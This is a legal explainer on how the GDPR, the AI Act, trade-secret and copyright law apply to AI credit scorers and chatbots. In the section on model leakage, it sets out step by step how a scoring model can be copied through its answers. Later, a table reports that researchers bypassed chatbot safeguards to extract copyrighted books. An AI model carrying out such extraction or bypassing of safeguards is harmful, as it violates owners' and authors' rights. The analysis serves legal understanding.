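The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions, in Article 22 of the GDPR, with a list of cases in which companies may make them. It would also settle the dispute about necessity in the banks' favour, by letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A customer could still ask for human intervention, but the bank would no longer need to show that it couldn't reasonably use staff from the start.

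EDRi reported in March 2026 that the Council of the EU's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22, and welcomed this. The Parliament committees' June draft also appears to drop the change. Neither text is final, and the Council has already reinstated the article on AI training, which it had dropped. Until the legislators adopt a new law, Article 22 applies as it stands.

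### What Ben can ask for, and from whom

| What Ben can get | From whom | Law | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of how and why the bank uses his data | Bank | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Now |
| A copy of his data, including the score | Bank, and any agency that supplied data or a score | GDPR, Article 15 | Now |
| An explanation of a solely automated decision | Bank, or an agency on whose score the bank draws strongly | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Now |
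| Human intervention and a chance to contest that decision, if it rests on contract or consent | The same | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Now |
| Notice that the bank uses a high-risk system on him | Bank | AI Act, Article 26(11) | From 2 December 2027 |
| An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where the GDPR gives none | Bank | AI Act, Article 86 | In practice from 2 December 2027 |

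The software firm does not appear in the table because, as the bank's processor, it only helps the bank to answer Ben. Under the AI Act, the firm must explain the system to the bank. Its instructions for use must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. That duty has not yet begun, but the bank already owes Ben an explanation under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

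## Does either law cover the leakage of intellectual property?

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a credit agency claimed trade secrecy to avoid explaining its scores, but a model can leak a company's secrets even when nobody demands an explanation. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains a general duty to assess or prevent harm to the owners of models, secrets or creative works. Each law covers some leaks, usually because they also endanger people, and leaves the rest to trade-secret law, copyright and contract.

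### What can leak

Intellectual-property leakage can take three forms:

- Somebody steals or imitates the model. A thief copies the credit scorer's parameter file from the software firm's server, or a competitor sends the hosted scorer thousands of invented applicants and trains a substitute on the scores.
- Confidential business information surfaces from the training data. An engineer at a steelmaker pastes an unpublished alloy recipe into a chatbot whose operator trains on users' conversations. A year later, the chatbot gives the recipe to a competitor who asks how to make harder steel.
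- The model reproduces a protected work. Someone asks a chatbot for the words of a hit song and gets them almost in full, although the operator has no licence.

The software firm bears the loss when somebody copies its scorer, so it already has a reason to prevent copying. A legal duty would make more difference for the chatbot's operator, which loses little when the recipe or the song leaks.

### Copying a model through its answers

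An imitator needs only the access that every customer has. Suppose the credit scorer is a formula with 20 inputs, and the service returns the probability p that an applicant will default:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀

The imitator can recover the whole formula with 21 invented applicants. The first has every input at zero, which gives b₀, and each of the others changes one input to give its weight. If the predicted risk is 20% with no missed payment and 30% with one, the left side of the formula rises from −1.386 to −0.847, so a missed payment has a weight of 0.539.

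Copying the scorer is slower if it returns only "approve" or "refuse". The imitator can still find the income at which the decision changes by repeatedly halving the range. Locating it to the nearest euro between zero and €16,000 takes 14 queries, so a few hundred queries may be enough to copy the scorer's decisions.

In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues tried such attacks on commercial services. They needed 1,150 queries and about ten minutes to rebuild an exact equivalent of a decision tree trained on German credit records. Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller language models for less than $20, but that layer is a small part of each model.

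Competitors can instead train their own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures do not measure how much of Claude's ability the companies gained.

### What the GDPR covers

The GDPR applies to leaked information only if it relates to an identifiable living person. The alloy recipe isn't covered, however much the steelmaker loses from the leak. A songwriter's name is personal data, but the words of the song usually aren't, and the GDPR gives songwriters no control over who copies their work.

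The GDPR covers the theft of a model only if the model is not anonymous. Theft of the credit scorer, for example, is a personal data breach if the model reveals borrowers' data. A firm that protects its borrowers' data well during training may therefore have no GDPR duty to guard the finished model.

Privacy techniques don't solve the other problems either. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, so it protects a secret poorly if the secret appears in many documents. With ε at 0.1, the limit for a recipe in 500 documents is a factor of e⁵⁰, which is too large to protect it in practice. The added noise also doesn't prevent imitation, because a competitor can copy the noisy model just as easily.

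### What the AI Act covers

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Purely commercial losses |
| Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems | Where appropriate, measures against attacks on confidentiality | Leaks in ordinary use, without an attack |
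| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Trade secrets, and single-purpose models |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess systemic risks; secure the model and its infrastructure | All other models |
| Articles 25 and 78 | Companies that exchange information, and authorities | Respect trade secrets and intellectual property during disclosure | Leaks through the model |

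Article 15(5) of the AI Act matters most for the credit scorer. The Act doesn't define "confidentiality attacks" or limit them to personal data, so the term probably includes queries designed to copy the scorer or extract a lender's secrets. But the article's general rule concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a bank that pays for the scorer and quietly trains a substitute on its answers is an authorised user. The article also gives no legal claim to a lender whose secrets are leaked.

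Article 53 deals directly with copyright, but only for general-purpose models. Providers of these models must have a copyright policy that includes a way to detect and respect when authors have refused to let others mine their works. Under Recital 107, the summary of training content that providers must publish should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. A songwriter may learn from it that a developer copied a lyrics website, but not whether a particular song was in the data.

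The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further on output, and its signatories undertake to use proportionate safeguards against infringing reproduction. Following the code does not protect a developer from a copyright claim. Suno, the American developer of a music generator, relied on the AI Act when GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, sued it in Munich. According to Conventus Law, the court rejected the defence in July 2026 because Article 53 refers to copyright law without defining its scope. The court also found that the training summary exists to help rights holders enforce their rights and cannot replace a licence.

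Article 55 of the AI Act comes closest to a duty to prevent theft. It requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and Recital 115 mentions accidental leakage, unauthorised releases and model theft. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The requirement is meant to protect the public from misuse of dangerous models, though it also helps protect the developer's investment. Credit-scoring models fall far outside this class.

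Articles 25 and 78 deal with a different kind of leak, through the documents that companies must hand over to comply with the Act. For example, a software supplier may have to give documents to a bank that has become the provider, or the firm may have to give them to a market surveillance authority. Article 25 preserves trade secret protection in the supply chain. Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including source code, and to ask only for data they strictly need.

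These provisions give the steelmaker very little protection. If the chatbot runs on a model below the systemic-risk class, neither law requires anyone to check whether it reveals companies' secrets. The GDPR's impact assessment covers risks to people, and the AI Act requires no equivalent assessment of risks to the owners of confidential information.

### Does the Charter fill the gap?

A rights holder could argue that the AI Act already protects intellectual property as a fundamental right. Article 17(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that "Intellectual property shall be protected". Article 1 of the AI Act, in the text from Osborne Clarke, sets the goal of a high level of protection for the "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter", and Recital 48 lists intellectual property rights among them. Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights,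 without excluding any right.

This argument is convincing for high-risk systems. Suppose a provider sells software that marks school essays, a high-risk use, and its written feedback reproduces long passages from textbooks in the training data. The provider should treat that as a risk to the textbook authors' rights and reduce it. Leaving it out of the risk assessment because authors are not pupils would be hard to reconcile with Recital 48.

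The argument does not cover most systems that reproduce protected works, because chatbots and music generators are usually not high-risk and Article 9 does not apply to them. For the largest general-purpose models, a rights holder could argue that mass reproduction of books or songs is a systemic risk, since the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights. But the harm must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and reproducing a few songs would hardly be enough.

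The argument is also weak for trade secrets. The Trade Secrets Directive creates no exclusive right to secret information (Recital 16), so it is doubtful that a trade secret is intellectual property under Article 17(2) of the Charter. The steelmaker might rely instead on the Charter's general right to property or its freedom to conduct a business, but Recital 48 of the AI Act lists neither. Article 9 of the Act also does not oblige the software firm to protect its own scorer from imitators, because it concerns risks that a system poses to others.

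Even where the Charter applies, its protection of intellectual property isn't absolute. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice ruled that a court could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music at its own expense. It weighed copyright against the provider's freedom to do business and the customers' rights. By the same reasoning, the Charter would support proportionate safeguards against reproduction, such as removing duplicate texts before training, but not a duty to prevent every copy.

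Owners might also use the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which include "serious harm to property". The same clause covers harm to the environment, which suggests that it refers to physical damage. Another part of the definition covers breaches of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, and a rights holder could argue that copyright law contains such obligations. The breach would then have to be reported to an authority, but the reporting duty would not give the author compensation.

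### What trade-secret law and contracts add

The *Trade Secrets Directive* (2016), Directive (EU) 2016/943, gives companies civil claims against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Courts can order them to stop and to pay damages. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it meets all these conditions:

- It is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information.
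- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret.

A thief who copies the credit scorer's parameter file clearly acquires a trade secret unlawfully. So does a competitor who buys the file and ought to have known it was stolen.

Imitation is different, because Article 3 of the directive allows anyone to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. The firm therefore needs a contract that forbids the bank from using the scores to build a competing model.

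Copyright is unlikely to replace that contract. In *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), the Court of Justice held that copyright in a computer program does not protect what the program does, so a competitor may write different code that does the same thing. Similarly, a substitute model uses its own parameters to reproduce what the original model does.

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. If the bank lets a consultancy use the hosted scorer and the consultancy builds the substitute, the firm may have no contract with the consultancy. Breaches are also hard to prove, because 21 invented applicants look much like real ones in the bank's logs.

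A firm with a leaky model may also fail the "reasonable steps" condition. If the firm's own tests show that a customer could copy the scorer in an afternoon, and it neither limits queries nor prohibits copying, a court may find that it did too little to keep the formula secret. The steps need only be reasonable, so one successful attack doesn't by itself end the protection. Access controls, query limits, rounded scores and a clear contract would support the firm's case, as would the security test records it keeps for Article 15 of the AI Act.

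The steelmaker's case depends largely on how the recipe reached the chatbot. If the company let engineers use a consumer service whose terms permit training on conversations, it will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the recipe secret. Its case is much stronger if it had a business contract that excluded training and the operator trained on the conversations anyway.

But even a careful steelmaker may find that suing anyone does little good. A competitor that received the recipe from the chatbot is liable only if it knew, or should have known, that somebody had used or disclosed the secret unlawfully, and an ordinary answer about steel would not show that. Once many users can get the recipe by asking the chatbot, it may also stop being secret, and damages from the operator cannot make it secret again.

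### Does a model hold a copy of a song?

Copyright protects creative works whether or not they are secret. EU law gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction "by any means and in any form". If a trained model contains a copy of a song, storing the model may infringe copyright even if nobody asks the model for the song.

The main exception is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, on text and data mining. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable.

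*The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) says that a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work. The paper distinguishes memorisation from extraction, in which a user deliberately obtains the copy, and regurgitation, in which the model generates it regardless of what the user intended. On this account, the copy is made during training, and the output only reveals it.

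The Munich Regional Court adopted a similar view in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found reproduction both in the model and in its answers. Mondaq reports that the court inferred memorisation because the outputs matched the lyrics too closely to be accidental, and because a model gives each token of a text it has memorised a very high probability, often close to 100%.

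The court accepted that the mining exception covers copies made while assembling the training data, but held that it does not cover the lyrics retained in the model. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment permits AI training as long as the model does not memorise works. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, notes that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 and that the case could eventually reach the Court of Justice.

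A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which a picture agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. The judge rejected it because the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). In her view, the weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

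The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. GEMA proved its case with outputs that matched particular songs. Getty argued, as Tobitt describes it, that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy. The British court also applied a British statute on imported and traded articles, and the United Kingdom has left the EU. Different models can also retain different works, so one court could correctly find a copy of a hit song in ChatGPT while the other correctly found no copy of Getty's photographs in Stable Diffusion.

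Neither judgment is final. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) explains that the Court of Appeal will consider whether a model can be an infringing copy, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending.

### The Suno judgment and its critics

The Munich court extended its reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026. GEMA relied on six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA gave Suno's generator only the lyrics, a style and the title, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times until the melody appeared. The court concluded that a matching melody must have come from the model, because lyrics restrict which syllables fall on stressed beats but don't determine a tune.

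Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only six songs, and that models tend to retain works that appear often in the training data. It did not require an exact copy, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the song. It also found that repeating a neutral prompt does not steer the model towards a particular result, because the probabilities stay the same each time.

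Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the mining exception did not protect Suno, because it covers analysis but not the retention of the songs themselves, and because Suno had no lawful access after getting around YouTube's protection against downloads. Suno can appeal, but the court allowed GEMA to enforce the main prohibitions immediately if it provides security of €150,000 for each.

The court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Almost any large language model has probably memorised something, so this reasoning could remove most of the exception for such models. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń argues that treating memorisation as infringement undermines the mining exceptions, favours closed models over open ones and may discourage the development of AI infrastructure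 in Europe. Developers also have no practical way to remove a single memorised work from a model.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Both find this result unsatisfying as policy, and Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases. The test would spare developers from liability for works that nobody can realistically retrieve, but it is vague in borderline cases, such as a song that appears once in 176 attempts. It resembles the European Data Protection Board's test for personal data in a model, which also depends on how likely somebody is to extract the data.

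### How much do models memorise?

How much text a model memorises varies greatly by model and book. In a 2025 study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model, given the preceding text, would reproduce it word for word at least half the time. To do this, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B met this standard for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the books they tested were not memorised to any great extent.

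Commercial chatbots usually have filters against long quotations. Researchers at Stanford and Yale nevertheless got long passages of books out of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Monitor's *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovene reprint of an article in *The Atlantic*, reports. The underlying study by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the first Harry Potter book each model reproduced almost word for word:

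| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and the model then refused to continue |

These models date from 2025, and the book is one of the most widely copied in the world. A model is much less likely to retain a little-known novel in this form after training.

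Ordinary users rarely see such output. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that an expert for OpenAI found 24 verbatim outputs of news articles in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI commissioned that analysis for its defence in an American lawsuit. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure what a determined person can extract, as the book study did. A low rate would help OpenAI argue that its answers do little harm to publishers' sales, but on the Munich court's reasoning it would not show that the model contains no copies.

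### What the Court of Justice may decide

The Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and in the chatbot's answers. The websites are free to read and earn money from advertising, so they lose income if people read the chatbot's summary instead.

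Gemini can search the web while it answers and base its reply on the pages it finds, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An article can therefore appear in an answer even if the model was never trained on it. Like Company relies on the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training to be hypothetical because nothing shows that Gemini trained on Like Company's articles. He adds that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some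 of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

Szpunar's approach seems more favourable to developers than the Munich court's, but it has limits. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not copy from pirate sites or get around technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable refusals, which can include a website's robots.txt file. Szpunar refers rights holders to the AI Act's summary of training content to check whether developers comply. The summary may show which websites a developer used, but it was not designed to trace individual articles.

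Szpunar distinguishes facts from expression in the chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat the news in an article, but a publisher's reproduction right may apply if the chatbot bypassed a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording and form so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

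Like Company's own example may fail this test, because it includes a detail that Gemini invented, and an invented detail does not copy the publisher's expression. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary mentioned a special pool, 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, that was not in the article.

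| Case | Does the model hold a copy? | Does the mining exception apply? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI* (Munich) | Yes, of song lyrics | To preparing the training data, but not to memorised lyrics | OpenAI appealed |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI* (London) | No | Not at issue | Appeal pending |
| *GEMA v Suno* (Munich) | Yes, of six compositions | Not to memorised songs, and Suno lacked lawful access | Not final |
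| *Like Company v Google* (Court of Justice) | The case turns on the chatbot's answers | Generally yes for training, in the Advocate General's opinion | Judges deliberating |

The opinion does not bind the judges. If they follow it and rule the training questions inadmissible, they will leave the dispute about memorised works for another case, perhaps the one involving OpenAI.

### A customer list under both kinds of law

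Some leaked information is both a trade secret and personal data. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a chatbot on its internal documents, and a competitor gets it to produce a list of 3,000 customers whose loans are about to end. The list is valuable to other lenders, and every line relates to an identifiable person. If the customers were limited companies, the list would still be a trade secret, but the GDPR would cover only the names and details of contact persons.

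The lender has a claim against the competitor under the Trade Secrets Directive if it took reasonable steps to protect its customer list. The leak is also a personal data breach under the GDPR. Whether the lender must notify the data protection authority depends only on the risk to the customers, not on its own lost business advantage. It can't cite trade secrecy to keep the leak from the authority. A customer who asks for access gets her own entry, and the rest of the list stays confidential.

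Restricting who can use the chatbot, removing customer names from the training documents and testing for extraction all support both the lender's security under Article 32 of the GDPR and its reasonable steps under the directive. But if the authority finds that the lender's security was inadequate, the competitor will cite that finding to argue that the list was never a protected secret. The finding would not settle the matter, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk to customers, while the directive requires reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

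Even if the lender lost its trade-secret claim, the competitor would not be free to use the list. Once it stores the names and contacts people, it is a controller too and needs its own legal basis. The customers could object to the marketing, and the data protection authority could order the competitor to erase the list.

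## Can one assessment serve both laws?

A bank that buys a new credit scorer after 2 December 2027 will need two impact assessments, one under the GDPR and one under the AI Act. It can write them in one file and do most of the work once, but neither replaces the other. Only the GDPR requires the bank to show that it needs the applicants' data, and only the AI Act requires it to routinely report the results to an authority. The bank also depends on a third assessment, which the software firm carries out before it sells the scorer.

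### Three assessments by two companies

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the software firm, as provider, to run a risk-management system throughout the scorer's life. The firm identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. After the sale, it adds any risks that emerge from customers' experience. It must remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and tell the bank about them.

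The firm must also test the scorer before selling it, against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. For example, it might allow the share of reliable applicants whom the scorer refuses to differ by at most three percentage points between men and women. If it chose that threshold after measuring a difference of 2.9 points, the test would be worthless. Article 9 covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so it leaves out the risk that a bank employee confirms every refusal without reading the file.

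The bank, as controller, has to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for scoring its applicants. Under Article 35(7) of the GDPR, a DPIA must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the bank relies on;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
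- the measures planned against those risks, including security, and a way to demonstrate compliance.

The firm will normally need its own DPIA for training on past borrowers' records. The GDPR gives the bank no right to see that DPIA, but if the firm hosts the scorer as the bank's processor, it must help the bank with the bank's own DPIA.

The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from only some deployers. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, need one for any high-risk system listed in Annex III except safety components of critical infrastructure. Any deployer needs one if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Most other private companies are exempt, so a supermarket chain that sorts job applicants' CVs with high-risk software needs a DPIA but no FRIA. A city council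 that uses the same software needs both.

Under Article 27(1), the bank's FRIA must describe:

- (a) the process in which the bank will use the scorer;
- (b) how long and how often it will use it;
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the firm's instructions for use;
- (e) how it will carry out human oversight;
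- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

| | Firm's risk management | Bank's DPIA | Bank's FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The scorer as a product | The use of personal data | The use of the scorer |
| Timing | Throughout development and use | Before the processing starts | Before first use |
| What it protects | Health, safety and fundamental rights | People's rights and freedoms, especially data protection | Fundamental rights |
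| Consultation | None required | Data protection officer's advice; applicants' views where appropriate | None required, though a recital encourages it |
| Notification | None, but authorities can inspect the documentation | Data protection authority, if a high risk remains | Market surveillance authority, with rare exceptions |
| Updating | Continuous | When the risk changes | When any listed element changes |

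The DPIA and the FRIA have different consequences if the bank finds a serious risk that it can't reduce. Under the GDPR, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts scoring, and the authority has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases. Article 27 of the AI Act has no such waiting period. The bank could notify the market surveillance authority of a serious risk of discrimination and start using the scorer the same day, although equality law and the GDPR would still apply.

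### What the bank may reuse

A deployer whose DPIA already meets one of Article 27's obligations may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or include them in the FRIA. The Digital Omnibus on AI introduced this rule in July 2026, and *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* reproduces the new wording. The original Article 27(4) provided only that the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA, which left open how much a deployer could copy from one to the other. Older guides still quote the original rule.

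The permission is limited to what the DPIA covers. If the bank's DPIA deals with hackers and storage periods but not with discrimination, a cross-reference does not help complete the FRIA's section on risks of harm. Article 27(4) also provides only for using a DPIA in a FRIA, not the reverse. The bank can still copy material from the FRIA into the DPIA, because the GDPR prescribes the contents of a DPIA but not its format.

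The July amendment left two other links between the assessments unchanged. Article 26(9) requires the bank to use the firm's instructions in its DPIA. Article 9(10) lets a provider combine its AI Act risk management with the internal risk management procedures that other EU law already requires. This clearly suits a bank that builds its own scorer, because financial law already regulates how banks manage risk. It is less certain that the software firm's DPIA counts as such a procedure, because Article 9(10) does not name the GDPR. Either way, the firm can hold one set of meetings and keep one list of risks, provided it meets every requirement of both laws.

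The bank may also save work under Article 27(2), which lets a deployer rely on an earlier FRIA in similar cases, or on an assessment the provider has already carried out. A bank that introduces the same scorer in a second subsidiary could reuse much of its first FRIA. The provider's assessment will be less useful on its own, because the provider doesn't know who applies to this bank or how the bank's employees treat the scores.

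The joint guidelines that the EDPB and the Commission are drafting may settle how far one document can serve as both assessments. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, described DPIAs as more general and FRIAs as concerned with specific cases. The guidelines should recognise that difference, but could still let companies cover both in one document. She added that whoever needs a FRIA will most likely need a DPIA too, but not necessarily the reverse. The slides from the same event, Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, also list transparency, responsibility in the supply chain, bias detection and AI decision-making as topics. The EDPB and the Commission do not appear to have published a draft as of early December 2026, so Article 27(4) is the best authority for a combined file for now.

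### The official templates

The EDPB adopted the first version of its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) on 10 March 2026 and consulted on it until 9 June. The template begins with the controllers and processors involved, then describes the data, the purposes, any secondary uses, and the equipment and other assets that support the processing. The EDPB (2026) says that once the template is final, national authorities are to adopt it either as their only template or as a "meta-template" that their own must be compatible with. Its use is voluntary for now, but the law firm Matheson warns in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* (2026) that it may become mandatory.

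The FRIA template is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote the questions with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and they follow the order of Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers, among other things, which deployers need a FRIA and when. The Commission is also seeking deployers to try the template on one of their own systems.

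Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send it to the market surveillance authority. An online version will be available. Under Article 27(5), the template must let deployers refer to their DPIA where relevant. But the authority receives the FRIA and normally not the DPIA, so if a bank's FRIA relies heavily on such references, the authority may soon request the DPIA. Copying the relevant passages into the FRIA is safer.

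### Mantelero's method and the Catalan template

The Commission's draft follows the legal requirements, but a bank also needs a way to judge how serious each risk is. The best-developed method comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty to carry out this assessment and proposes the main elements of a template. According to the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, Mantelero also led the group that developed a FRIA model for a Catalan network of data protection officers.

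A later version, Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), advises researchers who apply for EU funding. The Commission's research department published it, but it is not official guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains that the note's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high and does not convert the results into a single number. Each rating combines the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its gravity and the effort needed to reverse it. An annex to the note gives examples from 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. The note cites only the original AI Act, so it is useful for its method but not for its dates.

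The Catalan network DPD en xarxa has combined this method with a DPIA in its 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. The template starts with a single description of the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, which both assessments use. Organisations then answer questions to determine whether they need a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The DPIA part covers necessity, people's rights and data security, and the FRIA part contains a questionnaire and the rating tables. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 APDCAT also released a free desktop program that guides AI deployers through the ratings for each affected right. A bank could use these tools to work out its answers, but it would still have to submit them on the Commission's template.

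### A worked example

Suppose the bank receives 20,000 online consumer loan applications a year. It plans to run the firm's scorer on its own servers and automatically refuse applicants who score below the pass mark.

The bank starts by describing the system once for both assessments. The description covers each step from the application form to the refusal letter, the data the bank uses at each step, where they come from, how long it keeps them, the version of the scorer, and the employees who can see or change a result. It also includes the planned daily use of the scorer and the three-year term of the licence, because a FRIA has to cover the period and frequency of use.

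The bank then tests whether it needs all of this. The firm offers one version of the scorer with 20 inputs and another with 12. On 5,000 old loans with known outcomes, the larger version predicts repayment correctly in 4,310 cases and the smaller one in 4,295. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, which hardly justifies collecting eight more facts about every applicant. Before choosing the smaller version, the bank should check that it isn't much worse for young people or another small group, because the average could hide that. The bank must also consider whether it needs to refuse people automatically, which it may do only under one of the exceptions to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

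Next, the bank lists the people affected. It should start with applicants and distinguish groups that the scorer may treat differently, such as young people, migrants with short credit histories, and people on disability benefits. Past borrowers belong in the DPIA if the model retains data about them. They less clearly belong in the FRIA, which covers people likely to be affected by the system's use, but including them adds only one line.

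The bank now considers the firm's evidence. According to the instructions for use, the scorer refuses 10% of reliable applicants from the majority and 30% of those from an ethnic minority. The bank doesn't record ethnicity, but it can estimate from census figures that about 2,000 of its applicants belong to the minority. If 1,500 of them would repay, the scorer will wrongly refuse about 450 of them a year, compared with 150 at the majority's rate.

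The firm has also sent its leakage results, in more detail than the instructions must include. With access to the parameters, its best attack identifies 12 of 1,000 past borrowers and wrongly flags one of 1,000 other people. The risk to most borrowers is small, because an attacker would need almost all of a borrower's loan record, but the bank should still treat the parameter file as personal data.

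To rate the risks, the bank needs a rule for combining two ratings, and it should adopt that rule before it sees any results. The Catalan template has separate tables for each combination. In this simplified example, the bank uses a single table of its own:

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
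| **High** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

For equal treatment, the probability of harm is very high, because the firm's test has already measured it. Exposure is medium, because about a tenth of applicants belong to the minority. Together they give a likelihood of high. The harm itself is serious, since someone may need the car to get to work, so its gravity is high. The effort needed to repair it is also high, because a refused applicant rarely learns that the scorer treats one group worse. Severity is therefore high, and so is the overall risk. The bank rates the other rights in the same way:

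| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Risk before measures | Risk after measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of applicants | High | High | High | Medium |
| Applicants' privacy and data protection | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Consumer protection, for applicants refused without a usable reason | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Past borrowers' data protection | Low | Medium | Low | Low |

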